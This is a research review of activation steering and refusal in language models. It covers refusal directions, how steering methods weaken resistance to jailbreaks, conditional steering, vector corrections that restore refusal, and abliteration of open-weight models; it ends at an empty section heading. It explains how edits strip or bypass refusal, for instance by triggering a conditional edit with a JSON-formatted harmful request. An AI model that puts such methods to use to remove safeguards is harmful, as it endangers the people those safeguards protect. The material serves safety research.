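These figures don't measure lost refusal. t-SNE distorts distances, so a line on the plot doesn't correspond to any particular boundary in the model. Xiong and colleagues call the plot qualitative and the line illustrative. The figures also don't match the model's behaviour. The two edits moved almost the same share of requests across the line, but according to the fine-tuned judge, JSON steering cut Llama-3's refusals on SorryBench by only 3 points, while compliance steering cut them by 56.

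Harmful and harmless requests are already separate in the plots before the first layer processes them, so some of the separation probably reflects vocabulary. A better test would be to take *w* from the linear probe, calculate α(w·v) for each edit in the full space, and check whether refusal drops more under the edit with the larger shift.

### The problem of random directions

Korznikov and colleagues argue that overlap can't be the main explanation, because the directions that broke refusal in their experiments barely overlapped with a refusal direction. The cosines between that direction and the 30 most harmful features from Llama-3.1-8B's sparse autoencoder averaged 0.027, and the most harmful feature had a cosine of 0.005.

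Random directions raise the same difficulty. Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 of them on Llama, and 387 led the model to give harmful answers to at least five requests. But an activation in this model has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The cosine of −0.2 in the toy example would be almost 13 standard deviations away, so a thousand random draws would essentially never produce it.

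A small cosine can still matter if the vector is long, because the shift in the score is the vector's length times the cosine. If the vector is three quarters as long as the average activation, a typical cosine of 1/64 shifts the score by 0.75/64, or about 1.2% of the average activation's length.

Random steering produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. A normally distributed shift exceeds 1.7 standard deviations in a given direction about that often. One standard deviation here is 1.2% of an activation's length, so overlap could explain the average if a typical harmful request lay about 2% of that length above the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.3% for requests about fraud, which the model answered 13% of the time, and 3.6% for economic harm, where the rate was 0.1%. Researchers could measure these margins, which are not absurdly thin, so the small cosines alone don't refute the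 overlap account.

The pattern of failures is a bigger problem for this explanation. A random direction is as likely to point towards refusal as away from it, so about half should raise every score and break nothing. But most of the random vectors broke refusal on more than one request. Among the harmful features that the paper lists individually, some also have positive cosines and others negative.

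A feature that broke refusal on one request usually failed on another. If a single score determined refusal, any vector strong enough to break refusal on a high-scoring request would also break it on every lower-scoring one.

A vector's length could weaken refusal even if the vector doesn't overlap with the refusal direction. Models of this kind rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. Adding a vector three quarters as long as the activation, at right angles to it, makes the activation 1.25 times as long. Rescaling then shrinks the original part of the activation to 80% of its former size. In the toy example, a harmful request's score would fall from 1.2 to 0.96, just below the threshold. This is arithmetic, not an experimental finding, but it might explain why vectors do damage whichever way they point. It doesn't explain why different vectors break refusal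 on different requests.

Korznikov and colleagues think steering interferes with the nonlinear processing that produces a refusal. They may be right, but this explanation is too general to predict which vector will break refusal on which request.

### One direction, several, or a shared core

The differences between requests would be easier to explain if refusal depended on more than one direction. A vector could then weaken refusal of fraud without affecting refusal of other harms, and subtracting a single direction from the vector would leave much of its effect in place. But Arditi and colleagues greatly reduced refusal in 13 models by removing one direction from each, which is evidence against this explanation.

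Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that several directions control refusal. They searched for independent directions, meaning that removing one hardly changes how strongly the others are present. They found more than one, each with a much greater effect on refusal than a random direction, but the effect weakened with each additional direction. Models may have only a few such directions, or the search may get harder because each new direction must be independent of all the earlier ones.

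Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose an intermediate view. They compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks the model couldn't perform, and harmless requests that it declined by mistake. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

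Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but the way it refused depended on the direction. The direction from questions that treated the model as a person led it to emphasise that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. The features identified with sparse autoencoders may explain this, because a small core of them was active in all the kinds of refusal and many more were specific to one or a few kinds.

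The steering results may overstate how similar the directions are, because Joad and colleagues report their main figures at strengths where the models refused nearly everything, which leaves little room for differences to show. Under weaker steering, the directions differed slightly, and some of those unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

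A shared refusal core with more specific parts fits the evidence better than a single direction or a set of unrelated ones. Overlap with the core would explain why one cosine predicts so much in the audit by Li and colleagues. The specific parts would explain why subtracting one direction has so little effect, and perhaps why Korznikov and colleagues found vectors so inconsistent from request to request. Nobody designed these experiments to be combined, though, and they cover different models and kinds of vector.

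The core may come from the repetitive wording of training examples, which would connect it to the first-words account. Labunets (2026) notes in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that many refusals in safety datasets begin with the same token. During training, each example pushes the model's final activation towards the direction associated with the token that should come first. The pushes all share a direction if that token is always "I", but spread out if the openings vary.

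Labunets measured the stable rank of activations in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Stable rank is 1 when a set of activations lies along a single direction and rises as they spread over more directions. For sets of 60 harmful requests, it was only about 1 to 3. Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening tokens for the refusals. More varied openings generally gave a higher stable rank, and removing one direction then undid less of the refusal. Labunets doesn't regard varied openings as a complete defence, and a single small model is weak evidence about larger ones. If the result holds more widely, the number of directions behind refusal will vary between models, depending partly on how varied the refusals in their training data were.

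## Do better steering methods cost more safety or less?

How much safety is lost depends on what "better" means and which part of safety is measured. Newer methods often produce more of the intended effect, and several leave refusal of plain harmful requests almost unchanged. But in the most direct comparison under attack, every method weakened resistance to disguised requests. Safety losses don't simply rise with effectiveness, because increasing one method's strength usually reduces safety further, while switching to a different method sometimes reduces it less.

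### Five methods on four models

Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce over-refusal in two Llama models, one Qwen model and one Gemma model, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They compared five steering methods, each built from a few hundred examples.

The JSON edit uses difference in means. The linear-probe method trains a classifier to tell the activations of helpful answers from those of refusals, and uses the classifier's weights as the steering vector. A supervised steering vector is made by adjusting the vector itself until the model is more likely to write a set of sample answers. ReFT-r1 combines both kinds of training. Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts part of what it shares with the direction for correct refusals, and ablates what remains of the first direction.

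The researchers wanted the models to keep refusing harmful requests, so they included examples of correct refusals in the training data. They also chose the strength of each added vector with this in mind, looking for the value that gave the largest gap between two rates on a separate set of requests:

gap = (compliance with harmless requests that look harmful) − (compliance with harmful requests)

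An edit that makes a model answer everything scores zero on this measure. None of the requests used to choose the strength contained a jailbreak.

Safety here means the share of replies to harmful requests that a second model judged harmless. On plain requests, safety mostly held. It fell in 11 of the 20 combinations of method and model and rose in the other nine, but only four of the falls were statistically significant. The largest of these was 10 percentage points, for the linear probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

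Goyal and Daumé then added each of 25 jailbreaks to the start of each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 prompts. Safety on these prompts fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations.

The 30-point fall came from the linear probe on the larger Llama. With the edit, the share of the model's replies to the jailbreak prompts that were safe fell from 55% to 25%. Compliance on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, rose from 84% to 94%. The paper reports these as relative changes, a 55% drop and a 12% gain.

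These percentages make the trade-off look worse than a count of mistakes does. Mistaken refusals on PHTest fell from 16% to 6%, a cut of more than 60%, while harmful replies under attack rose from 45% to 75%, an increase of two thirds. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, relative percentages make the damage look smaller instead. Its safety under attack fell by only 8% to 16%, the smallest range the paper gives for any of the four models, because 92% of its replies were safe to begin with. But its harmful replies rose from 8% to between 16% and 23%, so they roughly doubled even with the least damaging method.

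Goyal and Daumé's explanation resembles the toy example in the previous section. When they plotted the models' activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay close to harmless ones. How they chose the edit strengths probably contributed too, since they penalised an edit for weakening refusal of harmful requests without a jailbreak, but not of those with one.

Adding correct refusals to the training data made little difference under attack. The researchers tested four of the methods with and without those examples, and three of them lost about 17 points of safety on average in both cases.

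The supervised steering vector was the exception. Adding the refusal examples reduced its average loss under attack from 22.5 points to 12, but also removed most of its benefit. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a second set of harmless requests that look harmful, the vector raised compliance by 30 points on average without the examples and lowered it by about 1 point with them. One fixed vector probably can't push a model towards answering some requests and refusing others, so training on both may have produced a less effective edit.

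### Do larger gains bring larger losses?

Goyal and Daumé write that methods with larger gains generally left models less robust to jailbreaks. Their own results support this better on PHTest, which also supplied the training examples, than on OR-Bench, which contains requests from a different source. The table shows which method had the largest effect in each model, in percentage points:

| Model | Largest gain on PHTest | Largest gain on OR-Bench | Largest loss of safety under jailbreaks |
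|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Linear probe, 10 | Partial orthogonalisation, 57 | Linear probe, 30 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Three methods tied, 10 | Linear probe and ReFT-r1, 38 | ReFT-r1, 18 |
| Llama, 3 billion | Difference in means, 32 | Difference in means, 31 | Difference in means, 15 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Difference in means, 18 | Partial orthogonalisation, 20 | Difference in means and supervised vector, 16 |

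A rank correlation uses all five methods instead of just the extremes. It is 1 if the methods rank in the same order by gain as by loss, and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation between gains on PHTest and losses under attack is about 0.9 in the larger Llama and in Qwen, 0.8 in Gemma and 0.3 in the smaller Llama. With gains on OR-Bench instead, it is 0.7 in the larger Llama, 0.6 in Qwen, −0.2 in Gemma and 0.4 in the smaller Llama.

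Partial orthogonalisation is mainly responsible for the difference. On the larger Llama, it raised OR-Bench compliance from 43% to 100% and lowered safety under attack by 25 points. Difference in means raised compliance on that model by only 15 points and lowered safety by 28. On Gemma, partial orthogonalisation had the largest OR-Bench gain and the smallest safety loss of any method. The 100% figure needs some caution because the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, whether or not it was useful.

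A method can also reduce safety without bringing much benefit. When its training data included refusal examples, the supervised vector raised the larger Llama's refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench requests by 21 points, yet safety under attack still fell by 19 points. On Qwen, the same method reduced safety by only 5 points, the smallest loss in the study, but it also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33%, too large a drop for the edit to be worth deploying.

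Five methods are too few to establish a general relationship between gains and losses. Even if the two were unrelated, a rank correlation of 0.9 or more would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. The four models aren't independent tests either, because they share the same training examples, test requests and jailbreaks. The fall in robustness is much better supported because it appeared in every combination tested. However, the tests covered only fairly small models and one sample of 25 jailbreaks.

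The fall also occurs with edits that don't target refusal. Goyal and Daumé's edits to make models rely on a supplied document raised accuracy by 8 to 27 points when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training, and hardly changed it when there was no document. But when the document was irrelevant, accuracy fell in every combination, in Qwen from 25% to between 1% and 8%. This is perhaps less surprising than the jailbreak result, because an edit that makes a model rely on documents will also make it rely on unhelpful ones.

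### Stronger edits and better methods

Goyal and Daumé tested each method at only one strength per model, so a large loss of safety could be due to the method being imprecise or to their applying it strongly. To tell which, researchers would need to test each method at several strengths and compare the methods where they achieve the same effect.

Yang and colleagues compared steering methods on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each edit was meant to bring a chosen concept into the model's answers. They scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2, and averaged 11 measures of damage, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. For methods with adjustable strength, damage generally rose with the intended effect. But methods that train the edit tended to do less damage for the same effect than methods that compute a direction from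 the activations.

Stronger edits usually do more damage, though a better-made edit can do less. No steering method beat a carefully written prompt on both effect and damage. The most effective methods produced a clearer effect than the prompt but did more damage. One of them raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points and worsened the 11 measures by an average of 12% of their range.

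Yang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on weighting all 11 measures equally. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings, no steering method beat the prompt on both effect and damage. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure dropped to about 90%. A company that cares about one kind of damage might therefore reach a different conclusion.

The average is also a poor guide to refusal, which is only one of the 11 measures it combines. If an edit raised the share of harmful requests that the model answers by 44 percentage points and changed nothing else, the average would worsen by only 4 points. The result is good evidence that training can make edits more precise in general, but weak evidence that training protects refusal.

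Weak edits sometimes improved unrelated measures, and reversing the direction of the edit either removed the improvement or made those measures worse. Some side effects therefore depend on the direction of the edit, not just on the fact that the model was disturbed.

### Side effects beyond refusal

*SteeringSafety* uses 18 sets of test questions to cover nine areas of behaviour, including refusal, bias, reasoning, flattery and moral judgement. It tests five methods for steering refusal, bias and hallucination (false or unsupported statements) on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

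They scored each edit in two ways, where "old" and "new" are test scores between 0 and 1:

effectiveness = average of (new − old) / (1 − old), over tests of the target behaviour

entanglement = √(average of (new − old)²), over all the other tests

An edit that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If it also changes one of four other scores by 0.20 and leaves three alone, its entanglement is 0.10. Squaring the changes gives large ones extra weight, but it also counts improvements as entanglement. The researchers therefore separated 990 changes by direction: 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were larger and made up 84% of the sum of the squared changes.

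Deliberately removing refusal, which the benchmark includes to test how safety behaviours are connected, had the widest side effects. Social behaviours, including flattery, shifted by 13 points on the entanglement measure, almost entirely for the worse. Scores on everyday moral judgement shifted by 10 points, while reasoning barely changed. In individual cases, social behaviour worsened by up to 76% and moral judgement by up to 26%.

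Edits meant to reduce hallucination or bias had little effect on refusal of plain harmful requests, with entanglement below one point for both. This agrees with Goyal and Daumé's finding that control specificity mostly survives. But the figures combine five methods and three models, which can hide a larger effect from one method on one model. The researchers also cut replies off after 64 tokens, so they could have missed replies that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

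Edits meant to reduce hallucination had their least predictable effects on political views. Depending on the model and method, agreement with left-leaning statements rose by as much as 28% or fell by as much as 25%. The edits shifted Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, although they reduced hallucination in both.

Two equally effective methods can also have different side effects. On Llama, a difference-in-means method and a method based on the main direction of variation each improved factual accuracy by about half, but the variation method made the model contradict supplied documents less often, while the difference-in-means method made it do so more often. The variation method had the best ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for hallucination on Llama, but it made hallucination worse on Gemma. A developer therefore can't choose the safest method from results on a different model.

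An edit that does very little can still have a high ratio of this kind if its side effects are even smaller. One method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, the highest for that target, even though no bias edit in the benchmark closed as much as 20% of the remaining gap.

The choice of target may matter as much as the choice of method. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) varied the target but used difference in means throughout. They measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that in between a third and a half of all pairs, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards taking initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the model's detection of harmful intent changed nine.

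The links between traits often ran in only one direction or had opposite signs in the two directions. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects.

Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, by contrast, the same similarity predicted much of the change in attack success. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls* counted harmful answers to harmful requests, many of which included jailbreaks, whereas Ong and colleagues scored refusal on a four-point scale across mostly ordinary requests,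 plus some borderline ones. In either case, low similarity to the refusal direction isn't a good enough reason to skip testing.

An alternative is to estimate how a vector will change as it passes through later layers, using only text from the unedited model. For the larger side effects it flagged, this method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. These predictions could help developers decide what to test, but about a quarter of them would be wrong.

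### Steering only some requests

Most of the edits described so far apply to every request, but conditional steering applies an edit only when a request seems to call for it. *SteeringSafety* tests a version called CAST. The developer first finds a direction that separates relevant requests from others. For each new request, the program computes the cosine between that direction and the request's activations, and steers the model only if the result passes a threshold.

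The researchers compared three ways of choosing and applying an edit. Their standard procedure rejected any edit that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, as measured by KL divergence. Dropping this check made refusal and hallucination edits more effective but often more than doubled their side effects on other behaviors, called entanglement. Conditional steering, also without the check, was about as effective as the unchecked edits or better, with less entanglement. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only a little entanglement.

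Conditional steering edits the model's representations only for requests that need it, so a developer can get more of the intended effect with fewer side effects. This suggests that greater efficacy need not reduce safety. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reported in its abstract that slight gains in effectiveness sometimes came with severe entanglement, and conditional steering seems to be a partial remedy.

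Conditional steering is only a partial remedy because its threshold can switch the edit on when it shouldn't. This happened with requests that test for bias, which looked too much like the ordinary instructions the researchers had used to set the threshold, and conditional steering did worse than the alternatives. It also failed badly in one case, when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting supplied documents. The model partly stopped refusing harmful requests, gave far more openly biased answers and scored worse on moral judgement.

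*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that use conditions to strengthen refusal instead. CAST can switch on a refusal edit when a request looks harmful, AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the edit for each request, and SafeSwitch monitors the model's internal states and intervenes only when needed. If these methods miss a harmful request, the model keeps its original refusal behaviour, which is a milder failure than weakening refusal by mistake.

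Even a correctly triggered edit can change more of the activation than necessary. *GAPS* (2026) points out that earlier conditional methods, once triggered, still add the full vector to the activation, changing every number in it. It proposes changing only the numbers that carry information about the trait, and only when their current values fit the unwanted behaviour better than the wanted one. This might reduce the damage on requests that trigger the edit.

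Conditional steering protects refusal only on requests that don't trigger the edit, and an attacker can try to trigger it on purpose. If a company applies its JSON edit only when a user asks for JSON, someone who wants bomb-making instructions can ask for them in JSON. With an edit against over-refusal, the condition has to accept the question about the prop knife but not a disguised request for a weapon. Goyal and Daumé's plots suggest that disguised harmful requests and harmless ones can have similar activations. *SteeringSafety* tested refusal only on undisguised requests, so its favourable results for conditional steering don't extend to robust specificity.

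## Can the safety cost be taken out of a harmless edit?

In small models, developers can remove most of the damage that several steering vectors do to safety while keeping most of the intended effect. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) provides the best evidence. Its correction brought the average attack success rate below the unsteered model's in two models and to within a percentage point of it in a third. The method changes the vector itself, whereas conditional steering limits when an edit applies. Each vector needs its own correction, and the correction helps only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

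### Learning what to remove

Li and Kasneci also worked on *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, which found that most of the damage remained after subtracting a model's refusal direction from a steering vector. The new method still subtracts a single direction, *r*, but learns it from the model's responses.

The search starts from a random direction. At each step, the program subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along *r* and stretches the result back to its original length. It then runs the model with the corrected vector on three kinds of prompt.

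On harmful requests, some plain and some inside a standard jailbreak, it looks at words that usually signal refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". It measures how far their probabilities over the first four tokens have fallen below the unsteered model's. On prompts that bring out the intended trait, it compares the model's predictions over 16 tokens with those under the original vector. On harmless requests that look harmful, it checks whether refusal words have become more likely than in the unsteered model. Each comparison gives a loss, a number that rises as the result gets worse, and the search solves

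minimise L_safety(r), subject to L_effect(r) ≤ ε and L_false refusal(r) ≤ 0

Here ε is the largest change in the steering effect that the developer will accept. The zero means that refusal words should become no more likely on harmless requests. The program enforces both limits with penalties that grow while the vector is outside a limit and shrink once it is within it, though the final vector may satisfy them only approximately. One correction takes 90 minutes to two hours on a single high-end processor and does not change the model's weights.

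The safety loss is negative when the corrected vector makes refusal more likely than it was without steering. The search therefore looks for the safest model the two limits allow, even if it is safer than the original.

### Attack success after correction

Li and Kasneci tested two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama-3.1 model. They steered each towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness, which they chose because steering changes these traits reliably. They sent harmful requests in seven forms: plain, inside each of the three jailbreaks used in training, and reworked by each of three automated attacks that the search had never seen. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets:

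| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard refusal direction made a substantial difference only in the larger Qwen model. Removing the learned direction worked much better in all three models, although Llama's worst case was still nearly twice as high as without steering.

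The correction also worked against the unfamiliar attacks. When Li and Kasneci applied the original vectors to the larger Qwen model at the highest strength tested, AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, gained 47.7 points. With the corrected vectors, it gained 1.4 points. The highest strength was six times the one used to train the correction, so the result doesn't depend on applying the vectors at the training strength.

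Li and Kasneci report that correction kept attack success within 5 points of the unsteered rate at every strength and under every attack. This holds for averages over the three traits, but not for every individual vector. At the highest strength, Llama's original corrigibility vector raised attack success under one jailbreak by 47.2 points, and the corrected vector still raised it by 12.5. This exception matters because developers deploy individual vectors.

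The correction mostly preserved the steering effect. A language model scored answers for each trait from 0 to 10, and Li and Kasneci compared how much steering changed the scores before and after correction. On average, the corrected vectors kept 105% of the original effect in the smaller Qwen model, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen model. When they steered the larger Qwen model towards a trait instead of away from it, the figure fell to about 75%.

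The corrected vectors didn't noticeably increase mistaken refusals on ordinary instructions. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, no corrected vector raised them by more than 3.2 points over the unsteered model. However, Llama's original corrigibility vector had reduced mistaken refusals on XSTest by 5.6 points, and the corrected one reduced them by only 1.8.

An additional test used a vector for shorter answers, which is closer to ordinary use because few developers would want a more power-seeking assistant. In the smaller Qwen model, the original vector raised average attack success by 8 points. The corrected vector brought the rate 12.3 points below the unsteered model's and made answers slightly shorter still. This is good evidence that an ordinary change of style does not have to weaken refusal, though it comes from one vector in one model.

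The safety loss covers only the first four tokens, yet the corrected vectors made complete answers safer. This fits the first-words account of why steering weakens refusal, though it might not hold for reasoning models.

### What "separable" means

ICML lists the paper as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. The abstract attributes the damage to a component of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect. The experiments show that the damage can be reduced, but the claim that it is separable needs more caution.

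Subtracting a direction from a vector and then restoring the vector's length can add a new component as well as remove one. Suppose the steering vector is (0, 5) and the search returns *r* = (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product is −3, so the subtraction gives (2.4, 3.2), and stretching this to length 5 gives (3, 4), whose first number is 3 instead of the original 0. With a suitable *r*, the procedure can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away.

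This geometric point is not a finding from the paper, but it offers another reading of the results. A corrected vector might be safe because the search added a push towards refusal rather than removing a harmful part. The figures for the smaller Qwen model suggest that this was partly the case. Attack success fell to 15.7%, while removing only the damage would have returned it to about 24.5%.

Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight directions and found that removing just one gave the best overall balance. But once the program restores the length, all these searches can reach the same set of vectors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many directions account for the damage.

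Removing the method's limits is a better test of whether the damaging component can be separated. The original corrigibility vector raised attack success against Llama by 18.4 points, and the full method cut this increase to 1.6 points while preserving the effect on corrigibility. Without the limit on false refusals, refusals of harmless requests rose by 13 points. Without the limit on the effect, the corrected vector made the model less corrigible than it was before steering. Without either limit, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. Li and Kasneci describe the damaging component as separable but tightly entangled with both the intended effect and appropriate refusal.

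How much of a vector's effect survives also depends on how much safety a developer wants. With a tight limit on changes to the effect, the larger Qwen model's power-seeking vector kept 93% of its effect, and attack success fell to 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. A looser limit lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points but reduced the effect to 40% of its original strength.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, finds no distinct region for safety in a model's weights or activations. It reports that the directions with the strongest influence on behaviour amplify usefulness and harmfulness together. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two appear to conflict, because a developer only needs to find one vector that produces the intended effect without weakening refusal, not a distinct region for safety.

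Li and Kasneci's results are also evidence against a universal correction. The directions they learned for different traits in the same model had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. In the smaller Qwen model, steering with a sycophancy vector raised the attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the model's three learned directions from that vector reduced the increase to 4.7 points, while removing the direction learned for that vector brought the rate below the unsteered model's.

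### Matching activations and mixing examples

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, published a related method in July. It adjusts the whole steering vector while holding its length fixed, so it searches much the same set of vectors as Li and Kasneci's method. The main difference is what it measures. OPIUM compares activations at a later point in the model instead of the probabilities of words:

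loss = (distance from the steered model on harmless prompts)² + λ(distance from the unsteered model on harmful prompts)²

The corrected model should behave like the steered model on harmless requests and like the original model on harmful ones, and λ sets the balance between these aims. The search needs only 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts and takes minutes.

Aravindan and colleagues tested vectors for corrigibility and survival instinct on a Qwen and a Llama model. In Qwen, the original corrigibility vector raised attack success from 28.7% without steering to 45.0%. Correcting the vector lowered the rate to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on where in the model they compared activations, and two of the four locations left it above the unsteered rate. In Llama, attack success with the corrected vectors was below the unsteered rate at every setting they list. They have no principled way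 to choose where to compare activations, so a developer would need to test several locations.

All the harmful requests in the OPIUM tests were direct, with no jailbreaks. The tests therefore measured control specificity but not robust specificity, where Goyal and Daumé's edits failed.

Aravindan and colleagues also used OPIUM in reverse, to stop a vector that strengthens refusal from causing over-refusal. The original refusal vector cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full compliance with harmless requests that look harmful from 56% to 38%. The corrected vector raised compliance to 61%, but attack success rose back to 27.5%, which undid nearly three quarters of the safety gain. Helpful and harmful compliance are evidently harder to separate when the vector targets refusal itself.

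Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler method, changing the examples behind their compliance vector instead of searching separately for a safe vector. They paired 50 harmless instructions with agreement and 50 harmful requests with refusals, then extracted the main direction as before. In a preliminary test on Llama-3, attack success on plain requests was 5% with the new vector, 36% with the original and 4% without steering. Under an automated attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%, in the same order.

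The new vector may be safe partly because it does very little. Of 100 harmless requests, the unsteered model refused two, the model with the new vector one, and the model with the original vector none. A vector with no effect would have produced almost the same safety figures. Adding correct refusals also did little to help most of Goyal and Daumé's methods under attack. Xiong and colleagues tested the mixed examples on only one model and only for compliance steering.

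None of these three experiments corrected a vector for JSON, which might be harder. A developer who needs valid JSON would want even refusals to start with a bracket, but Li and Kasneci's safety loss rewards the usual refusal words in the first four tokens. Aravindan and colleagues expect a similar problem with edits that change the language of an answer, because matching the original model on harmful requests could turn refusals back into English.

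Edits made during training leave no vector for these methods to correct afterwards. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and then removes it, to reduce how much of the trait training builds into the weights. They didn't test a correction, but their results show how difficult it would be to evaluate one. As they increased the strength of sycophancy steering in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, while attack success on HarmBench started and ended at 48%. Li and Kasneci took all their harmful test requests from a single collection, so their corrected vectors could still fail on another.

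### Who the correction protects

Li and Kasneci's results are a counterexample to the idea that a precise edit must make a model less safe. The results don't show that better methods will preserve refusal by default, because the search had to include refusal as an explicit goal. A developer who optimised only for shorter answers would have no reason to look for the safer vector.

A company that steers a model on its own servers stands to gain most from the corrected vector, because its users can type prompts but can't replace that vector with the original.

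Someone who downloads the weights can leave the correction out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about external safeguards such as content filters, and the same is true of a corrected steering vector because it is also separate from the weights.

An attacker would probably gain little by leaving out the correction, though. An uncorrected vector for shorter answers weakens refusal only partly and by accident, whereas an attacker can target refusal directly. The people most likely to use uncorrected vectors are developers who mean no harm and have never checked whether their vectors weaken refusal. For them, the obstacle to making the correction is effort. A steering vector can take a few hundred examples and almost no computing, while Li and Kasneci's correction used more than 1,800 harmful prompts, about 1,000 harmless ones and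 a new search for each vector.

If a developer wrote a corrected vector into the weights before sharing a model, people who used the file unmodified would presumably get the new style with refusal intact. Anyone with the file could still edit it further, including to remove refusal.

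## Have better editing methods made it easier to strip safeguards in practice?

Better editing methods may have made it somewhat easier to strip safeguards from open-weight models, but nobody has measured by how much. People who remove refusal have borrowed ideas from editing done for harmless purposes, and they openly share and sell the resulting models. However, cheap fine-tuning could already remove refusal before abliteration became widely known in 2024.

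### Borrowed ideas

Refusal is a convenient test case for a new steering method. A chat model refuses some requests and answers others, and its refusals usually contain recognisable phrases, so researchers can quickly see whether an edit has worked. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes two early examples. One project found directions for several concepts, including harmlessness, and the other steered refusal and other behaviours in Llama 2 chat models. Both projects were about controlling models in general, but a method that can strengthen refusal can often weaken it too.

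The clearest reuse concerns collateral damage. Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model's weights, such as the name of a country's president, and the main difficulty is that the change tends to disturb other facts. A method called AlphaEdit deals with this by restricting which changes it makes. If a layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers *k* by its weights *W*, and an edit adds Δ to those weights, the output becomes

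(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk

AlphaEdit only allows changes to a layer's weights that keep the layer's output the same for the facts it should preserve. Young reports that one variant of abliteration uses this rule to protect the model's ordinary behaviour.

The rule may not transfer well, because it can also block the removal of refusal. Suppose the list for a harmful request is an even mixture of the lists for two harmless ones, so that k₃ = 0.5k₁ + 0.5k₂. If Δk₁ and Δk₂ are both zero, Δk₃ is also zero, and the edit has no effect on the harmful request. Real requests overlap less neatly, but Young raises the same concern about harmful and harmless activations that share directions.

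Concept erasure, another line of harmless research, deletes one property, such as gender, from a model's activations while changing as little else as possible. Work on removing refusal has a similar goal, and one variant is designed to preserve directions connected with the model's abilities and writing style.

According to Young, there is little evidence that these borrowed refinements helped. Some are described mainly in blog posts, and the preprints on others report tests only on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

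There is also evidence that removing refusal still changes other behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and stripped models from two families over 21,600 decisions on a task unrelated to refusal. The stripped models made more optimistic decisions in both families, as the researchers had predicted beforehand, and worse instruction-following didn't explain the shift. The models' expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. An earlier finding that removing refusal also removed doubt turned out to come from comparing mismatched files.

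### Newer models are not uniformly harder to strip

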